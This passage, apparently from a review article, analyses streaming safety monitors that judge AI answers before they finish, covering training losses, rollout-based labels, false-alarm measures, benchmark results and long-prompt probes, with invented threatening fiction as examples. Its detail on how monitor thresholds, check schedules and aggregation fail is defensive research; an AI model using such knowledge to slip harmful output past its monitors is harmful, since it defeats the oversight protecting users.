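The excess column is the part due to judging early, and it grows with model size. These classifiers weren't especially quick to stop an answer, since on prefixes the two larger ones needed ten scores above 0.9 and the smallest needed five. With training on partial text, SCM at 7 billion parameters flagged fewer harmless answers on prefixes than the ordinary classifier of the same size did on whole answers.

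SCM's training combines three losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{tok}} + (1-\alpha)L_{\text{hol}} + \beta L_{\text{logic}}.$$

The first measures errors on single tokens and the second measures errors on the whole answer. The third links the two. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the score for the whole answer and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score, then

$$L_{\text{logic}} = -\log(1 - c_{\text{hol}} + c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}).$$

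This loss is large when the monitor classifies the whole answer as harmful but no single token as harmful. It is zero when $c_{\text{hol}} = 0$, whatever the token scores are, so it does nothing to discourage false alarms on an answer that the monitor correctly classifies as harmless as a whole. At 7 billion parameters, adding this loss raised the share of harmful answers caught from 92.4 to 97.2 per cent, but false alarms also rose, from 0.7 to 2.3 per cent. The smallest model showed the same pattern, but the middle one improved on both measures.

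SCM stops an answer once it counts $k$ harmful tokens ($k$ was 4 in the main tests). Raising $k$ from 1 to 10 increased precision, the share of flags that are correct, from about 0.84 to 0.98. Recall, the share of harmful answers caught, fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. The tokens don't have to be next to each other, which could be a problem for long texts. If a monitor wrongly marks one token in every 500, a harmless story of 2,000 tokens will get four false marks on average, enough to stop it.

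Yu and colleagues train their sentence-by-sentence monitor without word labels, first on complete conversations and then on prefixes. The monitor thus learns to apply the policy with the full context before it has to apply it to partial text.

### The first unsafe point

Another approach is to find the point where a harmful text becomes harmful. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes using this approach for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a token-by-token monitor from the Qwen team.

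For each prefix of a harmful answer, several language models write continuations, called rollouts. A second version of Qwen3Guard, which reads complete texts, judges each completed text. If it judges at least 85 per cent of them harmful or doubtful, another language model reads the prefix alone and decides whether it is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. The first token that meets both conditions becomes the boundary. Tokens before it are labelled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones get the finished text's label. Zhao and colleagues chose 85 per cent because it matched human judgements well in early trials.

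The first condition protects ambiguous passages. If a fifth of the rollouts turn the train letter into a detective story, the share of harmful rollouts stays below 85 per cent and the letter counts as safe, even in the training text where it was a real threat. If the rollout models rarely write a detective story, the letter counts as unsafe in that text and safe in the crime scene, so the same opening again has conflicting labels. The second condition keeps innocent first words out of the unsafe part, since some models write harmful continuations almost regardless of how the text begins.

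*Run One, Get Two* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which a "teacher" model marks where the unsafe content starts. It applies the teacher only to answers already labelled unsafe, so the teacher can't mark an alarming passage in a harmless answer as unsafe. During training, the monitor scores additional positions chosen at random from each answer.

Labelling everything after the boundary as unsafe turns harmless sentences late in a harmful answer into harmful examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) labels separate chunks instead. In matched experiments, probes trained on chunk labels located harm more accurately than probes trained on one label for the whole record. The finished probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful chunks, at a threshold that flagged at most 5 per cent of harmless records in validation. It also stops flagging when the writing model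 goes on to refuse. For a text like the crime scene, though, a falling score would show only that the latest chunk is harmless, not that the inspector has changed the meaning of the letter.

Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", for text whose harmfulness depends on context or on the policy. To assign it, Zhao and colleagues split their data in half and trained two models on each half, one inclined to flag text and one inclined to let it through. Each pair then labelled the half it had not been trained on, and texts on which the two models disagreed were labelled controversial. A service can treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

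This label applies to complete texts on which the two models disagree, because reasonable policies differ on them. The train letter is doubtful for a different reason, since the rest of it is missing. Both models might agree about either ending, so the loose mode might still flag it. In a test by Kavumba and colleagues, the loose mode of the largest version flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless answers and the strict mode 4.6 per cent. That result is odd, because treating doubtful text as safe should reduce the number of flags.

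Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the policy behind the labels. Qwen3Guard's "violent" category covers both instructions for violence and "depictions of violence". Under a literal reading, a fight in a novel breaks this policy however it ends, so flagging it isn't a false alarm. On a fiction-writing service with a more permissive policy, the same flag would be a false alarm, and the monitor would raise it even on the complete scene.

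Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe or controversial. This rule removes isolated errors but is a much weaker filter than averaging over 16 tokens, and a threatening sentence easily meets the condition for a flag. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter version is prone to "severe overfitting" to the meanings of single tokens. A monitor with that fault would react to the name of a weapon in a history book. *NExT-Guard* uses no token labels and instead tracks signals inside a monitor trained on whole texts.

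According to Zhao and colleagues, the streaming monitor's F1, which combines precision and recall, averages about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete texts. In nearly 86 per cent of 813 harmful answers, the streaming monitor first raised a flag in the sentence that human annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. This timing test included no harmless answers. Zhao and colleagues warn that the monitor may be less reliable on ambiguous phrases early in an answer, and that both false alarms and missed harms may increase on unfamiliar material or in languages with little training data.

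### The expected harm of likely continuations

Kavumba and colleagues also use rollouts, but their monitor, StreamGuard, doesn't look for a boundary. It predicts how harmful the finished text is likely to be. For a request $x$ and a prefix $u$, the target is

$$V^*(x,u) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim q(\cdot \mid x,u)}\big[\mathcal{O}(x, uv)\big],$$

where $v$ is a continuation, $q$ gives the probability of each continuation, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a judge that scores the completed text from 0 to 1. Nobody can compute this average over all possible continuations, so Kavumba and colleagues sample $M$ of them:

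$$\hat V(x,u) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{O}(x, uv_m).$$

Each prefix had 16 rollouts, four from each of four models. The monitor learns to match $\hat V$ using the same cross-entropy loss as before, and at the end of the text it learns to predict the actual label.

Suppose 2 of the 16 continuations turn the train letter into a real threat and score 1, while the other 14 turn it into fiction and score 0. The mean is $2/16 = 0.125$. StreamGuard flags a text after two consecutive scores above 0.5, so a monitor that had learned to predict the mean would let the letter continue. A monitor trained to predict the highest score among the continuations, which is 1 here, would learn to stop the letter. A monitor trained to predict the lowest, which is 0 here, would learn to stop only prefixes whose sampled continuations are all harmful.

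The maximum also makes the target depend heavily on chance. If each continuation has a 2 per cent probability of being harmful, the probability that at least one of 16 is harmful is $1 - 0.98^{16}$, so about 28 per cent of such prefixes would get a target of 1. The mean varies less but is still imprecise. If the rollouts are independent, an estimate of 0.125 has a standard error of about 0.08, so it can't reliably distinguish a 5 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk.

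Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard with each kind of target. They counted false alarms on harmless answers from XSTest, a benchmark in which harmless and dangerous texts share many words. A stop was "on time" if it came before the end of the first unsafe sentence. All figures are percentages:

| How the rollout scores are combined | False alarms | Stopped on time | Stopped late | Missed |
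|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 92.6 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Median | 4.8 | 90.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Maximum | 6.8 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Minimum | 4.1 | 82.5 | 9.0 | 8.6 |

Replacing the maximum with the mean prevents 2.3 false alarms per hundred harmless answers but loses 2.5 on-time stops per hundred harmful ones. Using the minimum instead of the mean prevents only 0.4 more false alarms and loses another 10.1 on-time stops, so the mean is the better compromise. The difference in false alarms between the mean and the minimum may also be noise, since each varied by about 0.3 points between training runs. In another test, Kavumba and colleagues changed how many prefixes of each text had rollouts, and false alarms ranged from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent with no clear pattern.

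StreamGuard's main gain over Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode was in catching harmful text. At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard stopped 92.6 per cent of harmful answers on time and missed 4.9 per cent, while Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 89.9 per cent on time and missed 7.9 per cent. StreamGuard also had a higher average F1 on answers (81.9 against 80.4) and a higher F1 on requests (88.2 against 86.7). False alarms were almost equal, at 4.5 and 4.6 per cent. At smaller sizes, neither monitor consistently had fewer false alarms. The 3-billion StreamGuard flagged 6.0 per cent of harmless answers, more than the 4.9 per cent flagged by the 4-billion Qwen3Guard-Stream, but the 1-billion StreamGuard flagged 6.3 per cent, fewer than the 7.1 per cent flagged by the 0.6-billion Qwen monitor.

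The targets belong to stretches of text rather than to one model's tokens, so Kavumba and colleagues could reuse them to train monitors built on other models. A monitor built on a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma flagged 5.2 per cent of harmless answers, while one built on a 0.3-billion-parameter version flagged 11.6 per cent. The monitors were fast enough for streaming, since they took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision and the faster of the two models generating text in the test needed 9.8 milliseconds per token.

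### What the forecasts depend on

*Constitutional Classifiers++* and Kavumba and colleagues disagree about what a score for a partial text should mean. *Constitutional Classifiers++* adjusts the loss so that the probe can give a harmless opening a low score, even if harm often follows. Kavumba and colleagues want a high score for "To build a bomb, first you must", although these words contain no instructions yet.

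A monitor that uses this kind of forecast will stop some harmless texts even if the forecast is perfectly accurate. For example, 40 per cent of prefixes with a true risk of 0.6 lead to harmless texts, and a monitor that stops every text with a forecast risk above 0.5 will stop all of them.

The forecasts depend on which models write the rollouts. When Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters wrote them all, StreamGuard stopped 93.8 per cent of harmful answers on time and flagged 5.2 per cent of harmless ones. With Qwen2.5 at 7 billion parameters, the figures were 85.9 and 4.4 per cent. Only the difference in on-time stops is larger than the variation between training runs. Kavumba and colleagues note that a model that refuses too often will make dangerous prefixes look safe, while one that readily writes harmful text can make ordinary openings look risky. Mixing four models reduces the influence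 of any one, but the monitor may eventually watch a model unlike any of the four.

This difference between models can be large. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 request-answer pairs from seven models. At least 93 per cent of the answers to requests labelled malicious were safe. Of all the requests, 8.5 per cent led at least one model to answer harmfully, and 3.5 per cent of those led all seven to. A forecast based on a compliant model would therefore overstate the risk for a careful one, and a service using that forecast could stop answers that were about to turn into a warning or a refusal.

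The same study gives some support to judging early. Monitors trained only on full answers reached about 85 to 95 per cent of their full-answer performance after reading roughly a third of the answer. But this is an average over many answers, and the monitors may still have misjudged texts in which the reassuring part comes late.

Kavumba and colleagues made rollouts for StreamGuard's training data only from requests labelled unsafe, because harmful answers in their datasets come only from such requests. This also leaves out the case that matters most for a novelist with an ordinary request. Every prefix of an answer to a harmless request presumably gets a target of zero. That could prevent a false alarm on the crime scene if the request was "Write the next page, and keep it tense", since the monitor's input includes the request and it has been trained on harmless requests that lead to harmless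 answers. A request for "a stalker's letter for chapter nine" might count as unsafe, and then the forecast depends on how often the rollout models introduce a detective. In FineHarm, too, nearly all harmful answers followed harmful requests, with only 160 of the 12,837 following a harmless one.

The judge that scores the finished rollouts is another source of error. Kavumba and colleagues used the full-text version of Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe. If that judge flags a finished crime scene because it depicts violence, the rollouts in which the inspector appears count as harmful too. The target for the letter then rises towards 1, although the monitor is supposed to learn that the letter often leads to fiction. More rollouts wouldn't correct this, because the judge mislabels complete texts. StreamGuard's 4.5 per cent of false alarms may therefore include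 answers that it would also flag after reading them whole.

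## Counting false alarms: measures and benchmark results

StreamGuard's 4.5 per cent of false alarms on XSTest is a streaming rate, one of three rates that a test of early judgement needs.

### The rates and how they are related

Suppose a test contains $n$ harmless texts, and a monitor checks text $j$ at $N_j$ points, the last of them at its end. Let $d_{j,k}=1$ if the monitor flags text $j$ at check $k$, and $d_{j,k}=0$ if it doesn't. The full-text false-alarm rate $F$, the streaming false-alarm rate $S$ and the excess false-alarm rate $E$ are

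$$F=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j d_{j,N_j},\qquad S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \max_k d_{j,k},\qquad E=S-F.$$

The maximum is 1 if the monitor flagged the text at any check. Yu and colleagues call $S$ the streaming false positive rate, or SFPR. Since the checks include the one at the end, every text that counts towards $F$ also counts towards $S$. $E$ is therefore the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags at some prefix but would clear at the end. If the monitor flags the train letter after the second sentence and clears the finished crime scene, the scene adds $1/n$ to $S$ and to $E$ and nothing to $F$.

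The same reasoning applies to every other check. Let $q_k$ be the share of texts flagged at check $k$, counting a text that has already ended as unflagged. Then

$$\max_k q_k \;\le\; S \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_k q_k\Big).$$

A monitor that flags 6 per cent of harmless texts at the third sentence has a streaming rate of at least 6 per cent, even if it makes no mistakes anywhere else, including at the end of the text.

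Measuring $F$ incorrectly can hide the excess. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a monitor that scores every token and never withdraws a flag. Its final verdict on a text repeats any earlier flag, so a researcher who took that verdict as the full-text result would find $F=S$ and an excess of zero. To measure $F$ for such a monitor, the researcher has to ignore earlier flags and use only the score at the end of the text.

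Two further measures describe how soon a monitor catches harmful texts. Let $f_j$ be the number of the first sentence at which the monitor flags harmful text $j$, with $f_j=\infty$ if it never does. Detection within $k$ sentences is the share of harmful texts with $f_j\le k$. Mean first detection is the average of $f_j$ over the harmful texts the monitor catches.

Leaving missed texts out of the mean detection time can make a worse monitor look faster. Suppose one monitor catches eight harmful texts at the first sentence and two difficult ones at the sixth, for a mean of 2. Another catches the same eight at the first sentence but misses the two difficult ones, so its mean is 1.

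Detection within $k$ sentences has a different weakness, because it counts from the start of the answer rather than from where the harm begins. An early version of HaloGuard flagged harmful answers a median of 40 tokens before anything harmful appeared. Such early flags score very well on this measure, even though the monitor had read nothing that distinguished the answer from a harmless one.

### How a small error adds up

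If each of $n$ checks wrongly flags a harmless text with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The average test answer in the study by Yu and colleagues has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so a monitor could check it 16 times or 160 times. With an error rate of 0.5 per cent per check, the share of harmless texts flagged depends on how far the errors fall on the same texts:

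| Checks | Every check flags the same texts | Errors are independent | Every check flags different texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 7.7% | 8% |
| 160 | 0.5% | 55% | 80% |

The outer columns are the bounds from the inequality above. Neighbouring prefixes share nearly all their words, so a monitor that wrongly flags one will often wrongly flag the next. Real rates are therefore probably lower than the figure that assumes independence, though they could still be far above 0.5 per cent.

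The benefit of Qwen3Guard's rule of two flags in a row would also depend on how the errors are spread. If each check had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of error, two errors in a row would occur in at most $159\times0.005^2$, or 0.4 per cent, of texts with 160 checks. The rule does little when errors come in runs, as they would in a passage that reads as a threat.

A method can run more checks than its name suggests. Yu and colleagues describe SentGuard as checking sentences, but their program also cuts at commas, so it would check the crime scene eight times instead of four. The program has no special handling for decimals or web addresses, so it would cut "0.5 milligrams" after the zero.

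### Five benchmarks, read piece by piece

Yu and colleagues built StreamSafe, a collection of about 61,500 complete and partial conversations, to test monitors on unfinished text. They generated potentially harmful requests and had language models write safe and unsafe responses to them, then added conversations from Aegis 2.0, an existing safety dataset. The test set has 1,200 complete responses, 683 of them safe. Many responses include the model's reasoning before its answer.

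They compared SentGuard with five monitors and two general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, which received only an instruction to judge safety. LlamaGuard3, LlamaGuard4, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen were all designed to read complete responses. Besides StreamSafe, the test used BeaverTails and Safe-RLHF, which contain questions and answers with safety labels, WildGuardTest, which includes attempts to trick a model, and answers to XSTest. The table gives the percentage of safe responses flagged at one or more prefixes:

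| Monitor | BeaverTails | Safe-RLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest | StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 13.40 | 10.54 | 4.89 | 6.47 | 9.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24.55 | 29.31 | 11.68 | 16.33 | 7.35 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 13.98 | 20.20 | 5.16 | 7.93 | 45.39 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream | 10.79 | 15.34 | 3.80 | 4.00 | 12.59 |
| WildGuard-7B | 23.76 | 26.04 | 5.71 | 10.95 | 45.15 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 9.86 | 15.16 | 15.22 | 14.81 | 59.41 |
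| LlamaGuard4-12B | 6.37 | 12.30 | 4.35 | 7.65 | 27.06 |
| SentGuard | 7.92 | 15.20 | 4.62 | 4.49 | about 4.8 |

SentGuard's last figure follows from its average of 7.41 per cent over the five benchmarks.

The order is completely different on StreamSafe, where GPT-5.5 has one of the lowest false-alarm rates, although it has the highest on three of the other benchmarks. Three monitors built for complete responses flag between 45 and 59 per cent of safe responses. A likely cause is the reasoning included in the responses. Before declining a request, a model often restates it and considers what an answer would involve. Yu and colleagues also remove the markers that separate reasoning from answer before they cut a response into chunks. A monitor may therefore receive a paragraph about making a weapon with nothing to indicate that it belongs to reasoning that could end in a refusal.

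The two versions of Qwen3Guard allow a closer comparison, since they come from the same team and are the same size. The streaming version flagged 12.59 per cent of safe StreamSafe responses and the full-text version 45.39 per cent. Some of that gap arises because the streaming version flags text less readily. Within two sentences it had caught 36.94 per cent of harmful responses, against 52.03 per cent for the full-text version. But it raised nearly three-quarters fewer false alarms, and by the sixth sentence it had caught almost as many harmful responses, 90.91 per cent against 95.36 per cent.

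SentGuard was faster than both. It caught 89.75 per cent of harmful StreamSafe responses within two sentences, and first detected harm at 1.68 sentences on average. It caught an average of 90.5 per cent within two sentences across the five benchmarks. StreamSafe is a favourable test for SentGuard because its training data came from the same collection and included early prefixes of safe responses labelled "safe". Its false-alarm rates on the four outside benchmarks are good but not consistently the best. On Safe-RLHF, it flagged 15.20 per cent of safe responses, about as many as Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream.

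Yu and colleagues also trained a version of SentGuard on complete responses only. Training on partial responses as well raised detection within two sentences on WildGuardTest from 61.27 to 88.73 per cent. They argue that the gain reflects more than a lower threshold, since it persists at later sentences. But a lower threshold could also produce this pattern, and the comparison includes no false-alarm rates that would rule it out.

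### What F1 can and cannot reveal

The same study reports F1 scores for complete responses. On StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard scored 95.3, WildGuard 95.4 and LlamaGuard3 91.8, which seems hard to reconcile with monitors that flag about half of all safe responses. The two kinds of number measure different things. If a monitor catches $C$ harmful texts, misses $M$ and raises $A$ false alarms, then

$$F_1=\frac{2C}{2C+A+M}.$$

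The difference between an F1 score and a streaming false-alarm rate would be meaningless, because F1 also counts misses and depends on how many harmful texts the test contains, while the streaming rate covers only harmless texts. The F1 scores here also come from one reading of each complete response, while the streaming rates come from many readings of its prefixes. A valid comparison needs each monitor's false-alarm rate on complete responses, which is missing.

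F1 does set an upper limit on that rate when the make-up of the test set is known. A given F1 allows the most false alarms when the monitor misses nothing. StreamSafe has 517 harmful responses, so for Qwen3Guard

$$A\le 2\times517\times\left(\frac{1}{0.953}-1\right)\approx 51.$$

That is 7.5 per cent of the 683 safe responses. The monitor flagged 45.4 per cent of them at some prefix, so at least 37.9 percentage points came from judging early. The calculation assumes that F1 treats "harmful" as the class to be found, as is usual, and that the row labelled "Qwen3Guard-8B" refers to the full-text version.

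XSTest permits the same calculation, because its 446 answers include 78 harmful ones. In per cent, the limits are:

| Monitor | StreamSafe: full-text rate, at most | StreamSafe: excess, at least | XSTest: full-text rate, at most | XSTest: excess, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen | 7.5 | 37.9 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | 7.3 | 37.8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 13.5 | 45.9 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
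| SentGuard | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 0.5 |

Most of the three older monitors' false alarms on StreamSafe therefore disappear when the monitor reads the whole response. On XSTest, the minimum excess is much smaller for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard but still considerable for LlamaGuard3. SentGuard's figures are less certain because its streaming tests counted "uncertain" as a flag and its full-text tests may not have.

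The streaming rate does not show where in the text the errors occur. If every StreamSafe response had 16 chunks and the errors were independent, an error rate of 3.7 per cent at each check would produce Qwen3Guard's 45 per cent. The same total could come from errors concentrated at one point, such as where the reasoning restates the request. The location matters because scattered errors call for smoothing, while concentrated errors call for more context.

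*ADTGuard* comes closer to a direct comparison. It scores the same monitor on the same answers, first by its verdict at the end and then by whether it flagged any prefix. Adding prefix flags cannot reduce the number of harmful answers caught, so any fall in F1 must come from additional false alarms. On one test set, with 284 harmful and 1,441 harmless answers, F1 for Qwen3Guard-Gen fell from 85.9 to 79.0, which means its false-alarm rate rose by at least 3.0 percentage points. The minimum rise is 1.6 points for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 4.5 for LlamaGuard4.

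SentGuard did worst of these four, with a minimum excess of 4.9 points. For this test, *ADTGuard* trained it further on labels for complete answers and ran it every ten tokens instead of at punctuation marks. So its good results on prefixes seem to depend on the training and checking schedule that Yu and colleagues gave it.

F1 can rise even if the excess isn't zero. ADTGuard's F1 on that test set rose from 83.9 to 85.9 when prefix flags counted, because it caught some harmful answers early that it cleared at the end. It may also have raised more false alarms, but we can't tell from F1 alone.

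Monitors with similar full-text scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless text before it is finished. *ADTGuard* compares two versions of the same monitor, trained with different targets. The first used the finished answer's label as the target for every token. The second gradually moved to targets that rise where the monitor's own risk score had risen in the previous round of training. The first version had a full-text F1 score of 92.66 and flagged 137 of 467 harmless answers at some prefix. The second had an F1 score of 93.67 and flagged 38.

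The counts also put bounds on the first version's full-text errors. It missed 10 harmful answers even when any prefix could trigger a flag, so it must have missed at least 10 on the full text. Given its F1, it can have raised at most 73 false alarms there. At least 64 of the 137 false alarms, or 13.7 per cent of all the harmless answers, were therefore due to judging early. A developer comparing only the full-text scores would have seen a difference of one point.

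### Benchmarks of alarming but harmless requests

Researchers who study over-refusal usually start from harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Röttger and colleagues (2024) built XSTest from 250 safe requests and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A safe request might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) contains about 80,000 harmless requests written by language models, as well as a smaller set of hard cases and some toxic requests as a control. *FalseReject* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has about 16,000 harmless requests in 44 categories, paired with answers that reason about the context, for developers to use in training models.

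These collections work well for testing whether a model refuses too readily. The researcher submits a whole request and checks whether the model answers it. As published, none of them marks where to cut an answer short or records how a monitor's verdict changes as the answer gets longer. A model could pass every item in OR-Bench while a separate monitor interrupted half of its answers.

Yu and colleagues and Kavumba and colleagues both used answers that were added to XSTest later. Each answer has a single label for the whole text, and both teams cut the texts themselves. Yu and colleagues checked Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream at punctuation marks and found a false alarm rate of 3.80 per cent, while Kavumba and colleagues checked it at every token and found 4.6 per cent. With 368 harmless answers, the difference is about three texts, 14 against 17. Sampling error alone is about two percentage points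 either way for rates of this size, so XSTest can't rank monitors whose rates are this close.

XSTest is limited partly because it tests for one particular mistake, treating a harmless question as dangerous over its wording. A monitor that reacts to the word "kill" will flag the answer about Python early and may well flag it at the end too. The crime scene is a different problem because its opening does read as a threat. A monitor that has learned to ignore alarming words in harmless questions could pass XSTest and still stop the scene.

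Ordinary questions produce even fewer false alarms. In the *SingProbe Technical Report*, Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged an average of 0.07 per cent of answers across five sets of mathematics, programming and general questions. The same model flagged 59.41 per cent of the safe responses in StreamSafe. The two studies differ in method as well as material, but a developer who quoted either figure alone as the model's false-alarm rate would mislead users.

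Benchmark labels also limit how precisely monitors can be compared. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard and attributed 19.4 per cent of them to wrong labels and 18.1 per cent to disagreements about policy, with some overlap. They judged 66.6 per cent to be genuine errors by the monitor. They developed the monitor, so they had a reason to blame the benchmarks, but the share they attributed to labels and policy is too large to ignore when monitors differ by a point or two.

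The excess rate is less sensitive to such mistakes. If a harmful text is labeled "harmless", a good monitor will flag it both at a prefix and at the end, which adds the same amount to $S$ and $F$ and leaves their difference unchanged.

### Very long harmless prompts

A monitor has more chances to make an error on a long text, even when it reads all of it. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested this with probes that read the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They took harmless programming requests and added publicly available code until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The short and long prompts therefore contained similar requests and differed mainly in the amount of harmless material around them.

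The results depended on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens. All figures are percentages:

| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 99.13 |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.88 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6 | 1.17 | 1.34 |
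| Best weighted average over any 10 tokens | 0.7 | 1.23 | 3.03 |
| Highest-scoring tokens, 20 heads | 1.12 | 82.14 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.06 |

The probe with the worst false-alarm rate has 20 parts, called heads. Each head takes the score of the highest-scoring token in the prompt, and the probe adds up the 20 scores. It found every long attack, but it flagged 82.14 per cent of long harmless prompts and only 1.12 per cent of short ones. Taking a maximum over tokens resembles checking a text repeatedly and stopping at the first flag. If each prompt had 900,000 tokens and errors were independent, a false score on two tokens in a million would flag about 83 per cent of harmless prompts.

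Averaging has the opposite weakness because it dilutes the signal from a short attack across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The linear probe therefore raised few false alarms on long prompts but missed almost every attack. The ordinary attention probe's false alarm rate of 0.0 per cent doesn't show that it works well either, because it missed 87.88 per cent of the long attacks.

Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens and needs no long prompts in training. Training the attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Every probe had its threshold set on short texts, which may explain why some failed badly on long ones. A service that tests its monitor on brief answers and then uses it on whole chapters risks the same failure.

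All these probes judged complete prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a monitor should stop an answer partway through. The 82.14 per cent is therefore a full-text false-alarm rate, and none of it comes from judging text before it is finished. For a streamed novel, errors of this kind would add to those caused by a misleading opening.

### A test that isolates early judgement

A sound test would start with finished harmless texts that people have read in full and judged under a written policy. Researchers would cut each text at the same points for every monitor, such as the end of each sentence, and record the verdict at each cut and on the full text. They should continue after the first flag to see whether the monitor later changes its verdict. Anyone can then use the complete record to calculate $F$, $S$ and $E$, and to work out what would have happened with fewer checks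 or with a rule that requires two flags in a row.

A benchmark should pair each harmless text with a harmful one that has the same request and the same opening, word for word. The train letter, for example, would lead to Inspector Marlow in one version and to a signature in the other. A flag raised before the two versions diverge counts as a false alarm on one and a detection on the other. Reporting these flags separately would keep guesses from being credited as early detection. The request should also vary across pairs, so that it supplies the frame in only some of them.

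Lenin and colleagues built a test of 332 pairs of answers. Each pair responds to the same request, with one safe answer and one in which the harm begins partway through. The early version of HaloGuard flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9 per cent of pairs, both answers in 45.8 per cent and neither in 40.4 per cent. It never flagged only the safe answer. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was mostly judging the request, which is the only thing the paired answers share. An F1 score on a collection of unrelated texts would not have revealed this.

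The partners must also be similar in other ways. In an early attempt by Lenin and colleagues, different language models wrote the safe and the harmful answers. A monitor trained on such pairs got 88 per cent of the test pairs right, but its average F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style. The same model or person should therefore write both versions.

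Results should be reported separately for fiction, history, security teaching, medical writing and ordinary answers. Suppose the monitor has a false alarm rate of 59.41 per cent on one kind of writing, which makes up 1 per cent of a service's answers, and 0.07 per cent on the rest. Most people who ask for that kind of writing will have their answer stopped, yet the overall rate is only 0.66 per cent, which seems tolerable.

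Separate results for each kind of writing would require 2,000 texts of each kind. If the true excess is 2 per cent, a sample of that size measures it to within about 0.6 percentage points either way, compared with about 1.4 points for a sample of 368.

A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on its threshold as much as on the texts it is tested on, because a monitor can always raise fewer false alarms if it is allowed to miss more harmful text. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a monitor that, when it checks each sentence, interrupts 95.0 per cent of harmful answers and 28.5 per cent of harmless ones. Its developers chose that threshold to stop harmful answers early, and the median stop came 7 per cent of the way through the answer. Comparing its 28.5 per cent with the rate of a monitor set to interrupt less readily would be a poor way to tell which is better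 at separating harmful answers from harmless ones.

To compare monitors fairly, researchers would hold recall equal. They would use a separate set of texts to adjust each monitor until it catches the same share of harmful answers, say 90 per cent, by the end of the first harmful sentence, and then compare false alarms. They should keep one threshold for all kinds of writing, since texts in real use aren't labelled by benchmark. Lenin and colleagues found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark raised average F1 by about three points.

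Some monitors can't be adjusted this way. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also tested one that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and 99.8 per cent of its scores were practically 0 or 1. For a monitor like that, the researchers would have to take its recall as given and adjust the others to match.

At a fixed threshold, checking prefixes flags more harmless texts than checking only the finished text, but it also catches more harmful ones. Suppose a monitor catches 92 per cent of harmful texts at the end and 95 per cent when any prefix counts. A service could then raise the streaming threshold until recall returned to 92 per cent, which would remove some of the false alarms. The test should therefore report the excess false alarms twice, once at equal thresholds and once at equal recall.

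## Fiction about violence and the history of atrocity

Novels and histories depict harm without teaching anyone how to cause it. Whether such a text is harmless depends on who is speaking, whether the people in it are real and whether the author agrees with the speaker. Readers often learn these things only after they have read the alarming words.

### Where the reassuring words come

Novelists often hold back the narrator or the second speaker who would show that nobody is in danger, because a threat is more frightening when the reader doesn't know who made it. Dialogue does this on a small scale, since "she said" usually follows the words she said. In this invented passage, the mark ‖ shows the earliest point at which a careful reader could be sure of reading a story:

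> "You will open the gate at midnight, and you will warn nobody. Disobey me and I will burn the mill with your sons inside." The miller waited until the voice had finished. Then he turned the talking mirror ‖ to the wall and went downstairs to count the sacks.

The opening quotation mark shows that someone is speaking, but a witness statement could begin with one too. Most readers would guess that this is a story when the miller appears, though a reporter could have written that sentence about a real extortion case. Only the talking mirror rules out a true account. A monitor that checks each sentence would have judged the threat twice before the miller appeared.

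Realistic fiction contains nothing impossible, such as a talking mirror, so proof that it is fiction may come much later or never. In a thriller told entirely through a kidnapper's letters, the title page may be the only thing that distinguishes them from real letters.

Historians often name and date a document before they quote it, which warns the reader in time. But some open a chapter with the document for effect, and most present the evidence before they condemn anyone. Here is an invented example, with the mark at the point where the historian's purpose becomes clear:

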